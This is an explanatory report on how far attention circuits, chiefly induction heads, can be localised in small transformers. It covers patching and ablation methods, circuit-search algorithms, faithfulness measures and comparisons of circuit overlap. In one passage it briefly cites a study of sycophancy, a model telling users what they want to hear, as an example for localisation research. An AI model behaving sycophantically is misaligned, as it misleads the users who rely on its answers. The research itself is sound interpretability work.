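# How far the algorithms carried out by attention circuits can be localised in small transformers

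## What is an attention circuit, and what would it mean to localise an algorithm in one?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Their designers choose how they learn from text but not what they learn, so a trained model may do a task well without anyone knowing how. Researchers try to find out through mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

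An attention circuit consists of a few attention heads, which are the units that move information from one point in a text to another, and the connections between them. Together they carry out a procedure that a person can write down. The standard example is copying. When a sequence that occurred earlier in a text starts again, the model predicts that it will continue as before. The same procedure works on surnames, rare nouns and digits, but the network might implement it in several ways. It might run every kind of token through the same two heads, use one pair for digits and another for names, or spread the work thinly over dozens of heads. To tell these cases apart, we need to know something about the circuit's parts and decide what it would mean for the algorithm to be located in a particular place.

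### Tokens, the residual stream and the two halves of a head

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small models of one to six layers with vectors of 768 numbers. Each position in the text carries a vector through every layer, and each component reads from that vector and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

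*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed the account of these parts that most later studies use. It treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A component can read what another wrote many layers earlier, unless something in between has erased it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every item in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring item is the model's top prediction for the next token.

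Two kinds of component write to the stream. An MLP block transforms each position by itself and moves nothing between positions. An attention head does the moving. What a head adds at position i is

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j (an earlier position, or i itself) and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that position i gives to position j. The weights come from a second formula:

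Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ)

Softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. (Both formulas leave out a scaling constant and the normalisation of the vectors.) Textbooks usually describe a head using four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these only act in pairs. The query and key matrices multiply to give W_QK, and the value and output matrices multiply to give W_OV.

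An attention head has two parts, a QK circuit that determines where the head attends and an OV circuit that determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues show how separable the two are with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because the model's only non-linearity is in computing the attention patterns.

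Heads within a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream independently, so one can study or remove a single head. Heads in different layers can build on each other, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. An earlier head's output can feed into a later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it carries. MLP blocks are harder to analyse this way because each applies a non-linear function to its input, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they studied. MLP blocks hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, so even a complete account of the attention heads would leave out most of the model.

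### The induction algorithm, on words and on digits

The copying procedure that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model is now called induction. In a text of the form A B … A, it predicts B. It needs only two heads, one in each layer. The first, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and writes the identity of the token there into the residual stream, which tags each token with its predecessor. The second, the induction head, compares the current token with these tags, attends to the position whose tag matches, and copies the token at that position to the output.

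Take the five words "maple lantern river cold maple", and then the five digits "7 3 9 1 7".

| Position | Word | Tag from the previous-token head | Digit | Tag from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | maple | none | 7 | none |
| 2 | lantern | preceded by maple | 3 | preceded by 7 |
| 3 | river | preceded by lantern | 9 | preceded by 3 |
| 4 | cold | preceded by river | 1 | preceded by 9 |
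| 5 | maple | preceded by cold | 7 | preceded by 1 |

The induction head forms its query from "maple" at position 5 of the word sequence. The only matching tag is at position 2, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "lantern". In the digit sequence, the head forms its query from "7", the matching tag is again at position 2, and the OV circuit raises the logit of "3". The algorithm is the same on both token sets.

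One layer cannot do this. A head's attention score depends only on what the stream holds at the two positions it compares, and in the first layer that is just the two tokens, so the score for "lantern" cannot depend on the word before it. Once some earlier head has written the tag, the score between positions i and j gains a new term:

score(i, j) = tokenᵢᵀ · W_QK · W_OV(previous-token head) · tokenⱼ₋₁

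For induction to work, the product of the two matrices in the middle has to be large when tokenᵢ and tokenⱼ₋₁ are the same item and small otherwise. The induction head's OV circuit also has to raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLP blocks can satisfy both conditions. In the experiments in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), training reached such a solution in a network of the same size, which learned an induction-type task where it had to give the label that had earlier accompanied an item.

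These conditions apply to each vocabulary item separately, so a trained matrix could meet them for nouns and fail them for digits. Elhage and colleagues checked their induction heads with a summary of the whole matrix, the share of its eigenvalues that are positive. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both halves. However, Elhage and colleagues cautioned that positive eigenvalues mean that a matrix copies on average, and that one can construct matrices that pass the test and still lower the logits of some of the tokens they receive.

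They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where the statistics of ordinary text could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), a two-layer model trained on artificial sequences with randomly chosen trigger tokens likewise had an induction mechanism that was active for any repeated token. Olsson and colleagues say the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", though they add in a footnote that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of A or B.

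The random-token test is good evidence that induction heads do not rely on a memorised table of word pairs, but weak evidence that one head serves every small group of tokens. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had a vocabulary of 65,536 items. If ten of those are the single digits, a uniform random draw produces a digit only about 0.015 per cent of the time, so the score of a head that failed on every digit would barely drop.

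### The algorithm, the circuit and the description

The table above describes an algorithm, meaning a route from input to output, without specifying where in the network each step takes place. A circuit is a part of one particular network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a working definition that is now common: a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that what counts as "the circuit" depends on the search method and on how recovery is measured.

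Different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to do induction, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares it with the usual one. In the usual circuit, the tag is stored at B ("lantern", position 2) and records which token came before, and the induction head reads it through its key. In the second circuit, the tag is stored at the second A ("maple", position 5). An earlier head attends from there back to the first "maple" and records its position, 1. The induction head reads this through its query, moves one position forward, attends to position 2 and copies "lantern". Both circuits produce the same output, but erasing the tag at position 2 would break the first and leave the second working.

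A third circuit doesn't need the earlier head. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head's key could be a blend of the current token's key and the previous token's. One-layer models never form induction heads without this change, but with it they showed the sharp gain in predicting from context that normally appears when induction heads form.

A researcher's description of a circuit is distinct from the circuit itself and can be wrong. The 2021 paper first reported that the induction heads in its two-layer model drew on a single first-layer head. The diagram was later corrected because of a bug in the code behind it. The corrected version kept the previous-token head as the main source but showed that two of the induction heads also read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. "A previous-token head feeds the induction heads" was therefore a fair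 but incomplete summary of the circuit.

Labels carry a similar risk. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. In a 13-billion-parameter model, far larger than the transformers this report focuses on, they found a head that meets this definition and also aligns English, French and German sentences, attending to the word that should come next in translation. Calling it an "induction head" correctly describes its behaviour on repeated random tokens but leaves out much of what it does on ordinary text.

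### What "localised" can claim

When a paper reports that a model's copying is localised in certain heads, it may be claiming any of the following.

- Few parts suffice for the algorithm and are needed for it. With everything else switched off, the model still copies; with only those parts switched off, it stops. (The switching-off is called ablation.)
- The same parts serve every token set on which the model can run the algorithm.
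- Those parts do nothing else.

The first does not imply the other two, though it can seem to because all three are true in the textbook picture of a single pair of heads. Three hypothetical models each have two layers of twelve heads and can copy both words and digits.

| Invented model | Heads that copy words | Heads that copy digits | Other work those heads do | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
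| P | one pair | a different pair | matching brackets | few parts suffice and are needed |
| Q | all 24, each with a small share | the same 24, with the same shares | every other task | the same parts serve every token set |
| R | ten, each with a small share | ten others, each with a small share | none | the parts do nothing else |

In model P, a clean two-head circuit accounts for copying words but not digits, so a researcher who tested only words could wrongly conclude that it was the model's whole copying mechanism. Removing the two heads would also damage bracket matching, so this would not switch off copying alone. Model Q can reasonably be said to have a single general mechanism, but that mechanism is not confined to a small part of the model. The heads in model R are dedicated to their job, but removing any one of them would have little visible effect.

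Even the first claim has two parts, that a component is sufficient for a behaviour and that it is necessary, and the first can hold without the second. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model to give the label that had followed a matching picture earlier in the sequence. The full model was right 99.99 per cent of the time. With the first layer intact and only the strongest of the eight second-layer heads left on, it was still right 98 per cent of the time, so one induction head nearly suffices. Yet switching off that head alone lowered accuracy by only a point or two, because the weaker heads together compensated for its loss. Removing heads only one at a time would therefore have suggested that no induction head mattered much.

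A part can also be necessary but far from sufficient. The previous-token head copies nothing to the output by itself, but without it the induction head has nothing to match against. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a relevant test in comparison models of about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads reduced accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing eight random heads left it at 4.40 per cent. The mechanism predicts a drop like this, but accuracy was so low to begin with that there was little to lose. In another of the models, OLMoE 1B-7B, removing random heads caused most of the same loss.

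The claim that certain parts do nothing else is the hardest to establish, because nobody has a complete list of what a model does. In practice, researchers test a circuit on a handful of other tasks. The result also depends on how broadly they define the algorithm. Olsson and colleagues describe an attention head that translates, which is something other than copying if copying means reproducing the identical token. But if the algorithm is "find something like the current token and continue as it continued", translation applies it to another set of tokens, and the same finding supports a shared mechanism.

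*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes a similar separation in its measurements. Besides necessity and sufficiency, it measures consistency, which is whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specificity, which is whether removing a task's own circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. Consistency in this sense is a weaker property than serving every token set, since the examples all come from a single task's data. Across six tasks and five models of two to four billion parameters, one property could hold without the other, and which one held depended on the size of the parts used to describe the circuits.

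### The units of a location

"Where" needs a unit, and a transformer offers several. For induction they look like this:

- A layer. The tagging happens in the first layer and the copying in the second. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a model with nine heads per layer divided its work this way. Even with the attention of all nine first-layer heads averaged together, it fell mostly on the preceding token. The location is sharp by layer and spread out by head.
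- A head. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such pair in GPT-2, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head.
- An edge, the connection by which one component reads another's output. "Head 4.11 feeds the key of head 5.5" is a narrower claim than naming the two heads, since every later component can also read what head 4.11 writes. The difference can be large. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the same circuits twice, first keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components and then only the connections their search had picked. The first method made accuracy look up to 85 percentage points higher.
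- An operation within a head. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) treats the query, the key and the weighted sum as separate nodes, which gives a two-layer model a graph of 23 edges.
- A token position. The tag that matters sits at position 2 and the copying takes place at position 5. Many circuit searches ignore this. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, made one decision per edge to keep or drop it at all positions at once.
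- A subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream. A head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions, so the predecessor tag can occupy a corner of the vector that other components leave alone. In *Talking Heads*, the authors altered GPT-2's handling of lists by varying a signal in just three dimensions.
- A piece of a weight matrix, such as the part of W_QK that responds to digits.

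MLP blocks divide further into neurons, and Li and Subramani's answer reversed when they used these smaller units on the same models and tasks. When they described circuits in whole heads and MLP blocks, a common set of parts made up 88.6 per cent of a typical example's circuit, but removing a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. When they used single MLP neurons, the common set made up only 3.9 per cent of a typical example's circuit, and that difference in harm rose to 29.4 points. These figures come from one of their two search methods; the other showed the same contrast less strongly.

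Localising a behaviour to attention heads and localising it to a subspace can also give different results. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three forms of sycophancy, a language model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The form with the most specialised attention heads did not depend heavily on them. Removing all of its highest-priority heads together disrupted less than 5 per cent of the layer's causal effect. The paper concludes that a representation can be compact, and easy to read or steer, while the computation that produces it is spread over shared components. Attention superposition, the hypothesis that different behaviours are spread across overlapping sets of heads, would be one explanation.

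Whether words and digits share a circuit could depend entirely on the unit chosen. Suppose one induction head copies both, but its W_QK matches words along one set of directions and digits along another, with no overlap. Damaging the digit directions would leave the copying of words intact. Counting heads would then give one circuit, while counting pieces of the weight matrix would give two.

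## How are circuits found, and how are two circuits compared?

To tell whether words and digits share a circuit, a researcher must first find the circuit for each. The search involves choices such as which inputs to compare, how to switch a signal off and how large a drop in the model's performance to accept, so a difference between two circuits may come from the model or from the search.

### Activation patching

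An activation is the vector that a component produces on a particular input. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one activation with another value, usually the one it takes on a different input, and measures how far the model's output moves. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the effect of a component c on an input x as

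effect of c = diff( f(x), f(x | do(c = h)) )

where f is the model, h is the replacement value, and "do" means that the researcher forces the value and lets everything downstream recompute. The function diff can be a change in a logit, in a probability, or in the whole output distribution.

The experiment takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original input, "maple lantern river cold maple", and the researcher stores every activation. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered input that lacks what the algorithm needs. In this example it is "maple lantern river cold stone", where no word repeats, so there is nothing to copy. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two inputs again, with one activation replaced by the corresponding activation from the other input's run. The logits in this table are invented.

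| Run | Input ends in | Signal swapped in | Logit of "lantern" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | maple | none | 9 |
| Corrupted | stone | none | 2 |
| Patched | maple | induction head's output from the corrupted run | 3 |
| Patched | stone | induction head's output from the clean run | 8 |
| Patched | maple | previous-token head's output from the corrupted run | 9 |

Noising puts a corrupted signal into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. Here the logit falls from 9 to 3, so the induction head accounts for six of the seven points that separate the two inputs. Denoising puts a clean signal into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient. Restoring the induction head's clean output recovers six of the seven points. The head computed that output using tags from the previous-token head, so this result does not mean that it can copy unaided.

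The previous-token head matters for the copying, even though patching it has no effect in the last row. The two inputs differ only in their final word, and no position in these models can read from a later one, so the tag at "lantern" is "preceded by maple" in both runs. Patching therefore replaces the tag with an identical value. If the researcher corrupts the first word instead ("stone lantern river cold maple"), the tag differs between runs and patching it stops the copying.

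Bayat Makou and colleagues studied copying in sequences whose first five tokens are repeated at the end, and they corrupted only the repeat. They note that their patches directly changed activations only at those five positions. A tag stored earlier in the sequence was the same in both runs, so their search could not detect its importance.

The corrupted input also helps define the task. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the corrupted sentence replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses "Mary" over a random name, not how it produces "Mary" at all.

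Patching a head's output changes what every later component reads. To test a single edge, from component u to component v, the researcher changes only v's input:

input to v = clean residual stream − u(clean) + u(corrupted)

This works because the residual stream is a sum, so we can replace one term in the input to one component while all other components still receive the clean version. Path patching extends this to a chain of several edges.

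### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a signal with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input. Suppose a head writes 12 units along some direction on the clean input, 9 on the corrupted input used for resampling, and 10 on average. Zero ablation lowers this by 12 units, mean ablation by 2 and resample ablation by 3. If later layers rely on always receiving about 10 units from this head, zero ablation will do a lot of damage unrelated to copying.

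Mean ablation avoids the worst of this, but the mean may be a value that the component never produces. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the example of activations on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. Resample ablation uses a value that the component produces on some input, but it requires someone to construct suitable pairs of inputs. Even then, the mixture of clean and corrupted signals in the residual stream may never occur in ordinary text.

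Resample ablation has become the usual choice for circuit searches, but it does not always recover the right circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their search method on two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. The search recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs, as resample ablation does.

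Mueller and colleagues later found that circuits discovered with resample ablation scored better than those discovered with mean ablation. For example, with the same search method on IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 0.03 for resample ablation and 0.29 for mean ablation. However, they also evaluated every circuit with resample ablation, and they say this match partly explains the advantage. The order reversed in a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the selected edges directly. Mean ablation scored 0.78 and resample ablation 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. I would not read much into a gap of 0.05, but it does not support the view that resample ablation finds more accurate circuits in general.

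### Pruning one edge at a time

Even a small transformer has too many edges to inspect by hand. GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of twelve heads, has about 32,000. Conmy and colleagues' Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's signal with its corrupted value.

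To decide whether an edge matters, ACDC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ), summed over possible next tokens t

If the full model gives "lantern" a probability of 0.90 and the pruned model gives it 0.80, with the remainder on one other word, the divergence is 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.20), or about 0.037. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. With H as the circuit so far, the pruning rule is

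remove edge e if KL(full ‖ H without e) − KL(full ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Say τ is 0.002 and the current divergence is 0.020. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.021, the edge goes for good. If removing the next edge would raise it from 0.021 to 0.060, that edge stays.

The threshold limits the harm of each removal and puts no limit on the total. A thousand removals that each cost 0.0005 would all pass a threshold of 0.001, and together they would add 0.5. Something like this happened in Pythia 1.4B, one of the larger comparison models that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. The threshold was 0.00063 and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.50, roughly 800 times as much. (Their paper prints the rule with the total divergence on the left-hand side, but a search that followed that version could hardly have ended so far above the threshold.)

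ACDC's best-known success was on the "greater-than" task, where GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The search kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. ACDC retests after every removal, so it accounts for the effects of earlier removals.

Its weaknesses are mostly about stability and cost:

- The order of testing can matter. Conmy and colleagues saw this in one of their cases.
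- The measure of success can matter. On IOI, ACDC missed the heads that push the correct answer down when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds.
- The threshold largely sets the size of the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved to the next threshold up or down on their list, circuits grew or shrank by a factor of two to three.
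- Each edge needs its own pass through the model. Extracting 75 circuits from models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters took about 736 hours of GPU time.

### Scoring edges with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if a component's input changed slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean signals gives an estimate of what patching would do:

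score(u → v) ≈ ( u(corrupted) − u(clean) ) · ( gradient of the output measure with respect to v's input )

Ferrando and colleagues explain that this needs two forward passes and one backward pass for the entire graph. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two inputs, but attention often doesn't change that way. For example, a head might choose between two positions. On the clean input, the correct position's score is 8 points higher before the softmax, so it gets an attention weight of 0.9997. On the corrupted input, its score is 8 points lower, and its weight is 0.0003. The true change in weight is almost exactly −1. But at the clean input the weight is so close to 1 that the gradient is nearly zero, and multiplying it by the 16-point drop gives an estimate of −0.005, which makes a decisive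 attention choice look unimportant.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging gradients taken at several steps between the clean and corrupted values. With five evenly spaced steps in the example above, the average gradient is 0.066 and the estimate becomes −1.05, close to the true value. The steps can run between the two inputs or between each layer's clean and corrupted activations, which takes more passes. AtP*, a related method, also corrects for saturated attention and for cases where a component's direct and indirect effects cancel out.

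Gradient scores can rank edges usefully even when the scores themselves are inaccurate. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a test on completing Python documentation in which EAP's estimates explained only about 27 per cent of the variance in the exact patching effects, yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC did.

A harder problem is that each edge is scored separately, so the top 500 edges may include one that carries a signal into a head but omit the one that carries it out. The selected edges are then important individually but don't work as a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC for this reason. In the four larger models, their ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2 to 15 per cent. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the full model's accuracy.

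### Learning a mask, and the problem of backups

Another approach treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the clean signal passes through:

signal on edge e = mₑ · clean + (1 − mₑ) · corrupted

An optimiser then adjusts all the masks together to minimise KL(full ‖ masked) + λ · Σ mₑ. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

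Because the masks change together, this approach can find groups of edges that matter only in combination. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' review, one version, Edge Pruning, found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those found by ACDC or EAP but had fewer than half the edges. However, the approach has more settings to tune, and some versions need too much memory to run on larger models.

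The optimiser may also build a circuit that the model does not have. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running their methods on a "reset" network, which lacked the trained network's ability to do induction. A mask-learning method with zero ablation still lowered the divergence there, and ACDC was less prone to this.

None of these searches identifies backup routes. Suppose that edges P and Q carry the same signal and either is enough for copying. Patching either edge alone changes nothing, so a method that scores edges one at a time discards both, and the resulting circuit fails to copy. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still carries the signal, and then keeps the other because it is the only route left. A learned mask with a penalty on size also tends to keep just one, and which one may depend on where the optimiser started.

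When a researcher ablates an important head, some later heads increase their contribution to the answer, which is called self-repair. The measured effect of the ablation is therefore smaller than the head's normal contribution. Self-repair differs from simple redundancy because the backup heads may do little until the important head is ablated.

The information flow routes method avoids self-repair by leaving the model untouched. It needs a single forward pass and no patching, and it keeps an edge if what one component writes closely resembles what another reads. The circuits it finds have so far been less faithful, as the benchmark results below show.

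### Scoring a circuit

Once a search has produced a circuit, four measures describe how good it is. Write E for the set of all edges in the model and C for the circuit. In the form that Bayat Makou and colleagues use, with averages over a set of test inputs, they are:

| Measure | Formula | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | average KL( full model ‖ C ) | 0 |
| Sufficiency | accuracy with only C clean | the full model's accuracy |
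| Necessity | accuracy with only E without C clean | 0, or chance |
| Minimality | number of edges in C ÷ number in E | as low as possible |

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio instead:

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(full) − m(∅) )

Here m is the difference in logits between the correct answer for the clean input and the correct answer for the corrupted input, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the fully ablated model and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

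Faithfulness can exceed 1. If the full model includes a head that makes the right answer less likely and the circuit leaves it out, the circuit might score 5, giving a faithfulness of 7/6, or about 1.17. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to find the parts that help with copying, but the circuit is incomplete as an explanation of the model's behaviour.

Averages can also hide failures. A circuit with a ratio of 1.8 on one input and 0.2 on another averages a perfect 1.0, although it is far from 1.0 on both. KL divergence is never negative, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel, but a low average can still include a few inputs on which the circuit fails.

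A good necessity score needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of edges at random, because removing a tenth of a model's edges might stop it copying wherever those edges are. Necessity also applies to the circuit as a whole. Copying may collapse when all 500 edges are removed, even if the model could still copy after losing any single one. In the example of P and Q, the circuit that contains only Q is sufficient but fails the necessity test, because P remains when Q is removed. This combination of results is a sign that the search has missed a backup.

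### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

There are two ways to decide which edges count as outside a circuit when testing it. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean signals. In source-level evaluation, all of a component's outgoing edges stay clean if at least one of them is selected.

Edge-level and source-level evaluation can leave very different numbers of edges clean. For example, if a circuit includes only one edge out of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, the previous-token head from *Talking Heads*, and that edge goes to the key input of head 5.5, edge-level evaluation leaves only that edge clean. Source-level evaluation leaves all 261 of the head's outgoing edges clean. Of these, 252 go to the query, key and value inputs of the 84 heads in the seven later layers, eight go to MLP blocks, and one goes to the final output.

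Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect on a deliberately incomplete circuit, containing only the edges that their search had selected under all five test conditions. Depending on the model, this shared core had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 with edge-level evaluation and 0.51 to 0.99 with source-level evaluation. The 85-point inflation mentioned earlier comes from this incomplete circuit. Their complete circuits already did well at edge level, so source-level evaluation had much less room to inflate their accuracy.

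They recommend reporting edge-level results as the main measure. I think the best main measure depends on the claim. If the claim is that certain heads carry out copying, leaving those heads fully connected is a fair test. If the claim is that they do so through certain connections, or that digits and words use different connections between the same heads, source-level evaluation cannot support it, because those connections stay clean regardless of what the search selected.

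### How the search methods stand

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, was an attempt to compare search methods on common terms. Mueller and colleagues ran them on four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. So that no method would benefit from a lucky choice of size, they extracted circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and measured

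CMD = ∫ | 1 − faithfulness(Cₖ) | dk, for k from 0 to 1

where k is the share of edges that the circuit may keep. This "circuit–model distance" is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model. A companion score, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve and rewards parts that help with the task.

These are some of their results for IOI, along with scores on the model they trained to contain a known circuit. For that model, a score of 1 means the method ranks every true edge above every other edge.

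| Method | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
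| Whole heads and blocks, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Averaged over all tasks and models, EAP-IG with steps between inputs performed best, and the other version of EAP-IG, plain EAP and the learned mask were also competitive. Circuits made of whole heads did poorly partly because the benchmark counts all of a head's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size, so these circuits cannot be as small.

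The row for exact patching is surprising because EAP only approximates that method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because they could run it on only a small number of examples. They also point out that the exact effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

These results are hard to reconcile with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that EAP-IG circuits hardly work at all at the size of an ACDC circuit. The tasks and models differ, but I suspect that much of the discrepancy comes from how the benchmark calculates its score. The distance is an area over all values of k, so circuits with up to 5 per cent of the edges contribute only about a twentieth of it. A method could fail completely below 2 per cent and still score close to 0.02. The ACDC circuits for Pythia 410M and 1.4B kept about 4 and 3 per cent of the edges, which is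 in the range where the benchmark is least informative. The benchmark also leaves ACDC out of the comparison.

The evidence for small transformers is even more limited. GPT-2 small answered at most 10 per cent of the items correctly on every task except IOI, so the ranking of methods for that model is based on IOI alone.

The benchmark became the basis of a shared task later in 2025, in which research groups submitted their own methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well for finding circuits: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. This is encouraging for comparing circuits, because instability between searches makes comparisons misleading.

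### Overlap

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the edges they share and divide by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. If a circuit for words has 40 edges, a circuit for digits has 50 and they share 30, together they contain 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 distinct edges, and the overlap is 30/60 = 0.5.

Whether an overlap of 0.5 is high depends partly on how much overlap would occur by chance. Two random circuits of these sizes in a graph of 1,000 edges would share about 40 × 50 / 1,000 = 2 edges, an overlap of roughly 0.02. In a graph of 100 edges, they would share about 20, an overlap of roughly 0.29. Because the circuits differ in size, the overlap also can't exceed 40/50 = 0.8, which it would reach if the words circuit lay entirely inside the digits circuit.

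What an overlap between two circuits shows also depends on how consistent the search is across repeated runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their extractions on fresh samples of the same kind of tokens. In Pythia 1.4B, two such circuits had an average overlap of only 0.385. An overlap of 0.385 between the circuits for words and digits in that model would therefore not be evidence of two mechanisms. It makes sense to compare the overlap across token sets with the overlap across repeated searches on one token set.

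The ratio also doesn't show whether one circuit contains the other. A circuit of 30 edges that lies wholly inside one of 60 has an overlap of 0.5, the same as in the first example. Reporting the shared edges as a fraction of each circuit separately would distinguish the two cases. The fractions are 100 and 50 per cent for the nested pair, and 75 and 60 per cent for the pair in the first example.

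Even a sound measurement of the overlap between two circuits does not show what the edges found in only one of them do. Those edges might carry out a different algorithm or be alternative routes for the same one.

### Transfer

A more direct test is to run each circuit on the other token set. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each circuit and a column for each set of test inputs. With invented accuracies:

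| Circuit found on | Tested on words | Tested on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Digits | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The words circuit works nearly as well on digits as the digits circuit does, but the digits circuit scores 20 points lower on words than the words circuit does. This might mean that words need something extra, or only that the search kept more edges for words and so happened to include everything that digits need. The full model's accuracy in each column also matters, because errors that the full model makes too are not evidence against a circuit.

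High transfer can come from the edges that the two circuits have in common, so it does not show what the remaining edges contribute. Transfer efficiency isolates them. Start with the core, meaning the edges that the search selected for every token set, and add the edges that it selected for one token set only. Then compare the gain in accuracy elsewhere with the gain at home:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other token sets ÷ gain on its own token set

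Suppose the core has an accuracy of 0.50 on both words and digits. Adding the edges found only for words raises accuracy to 0.80 on words and 0.78 on digits. The gains are 0.30 and 0.28, so transfer efficiency is 0.28/0.30, or about 0.93. The supposedly word-specific edges improve accuracy on digits almost as much as on words. A value near 0 would mean that they help only on words, and a negative value would mean that they reduce accuracy on digits.

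The efficiency is unreliable when its denominator, the gain at home, is small. If the gain at home is 0.010 and the gain elsewhere is 0.005, the efficiency is 0.5, but the two gains differ by only one answer in 200. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave the efficiency undefined when the gain at home is below 0.01. They also add the same number of random edges as a control, in case any extra edges would help.

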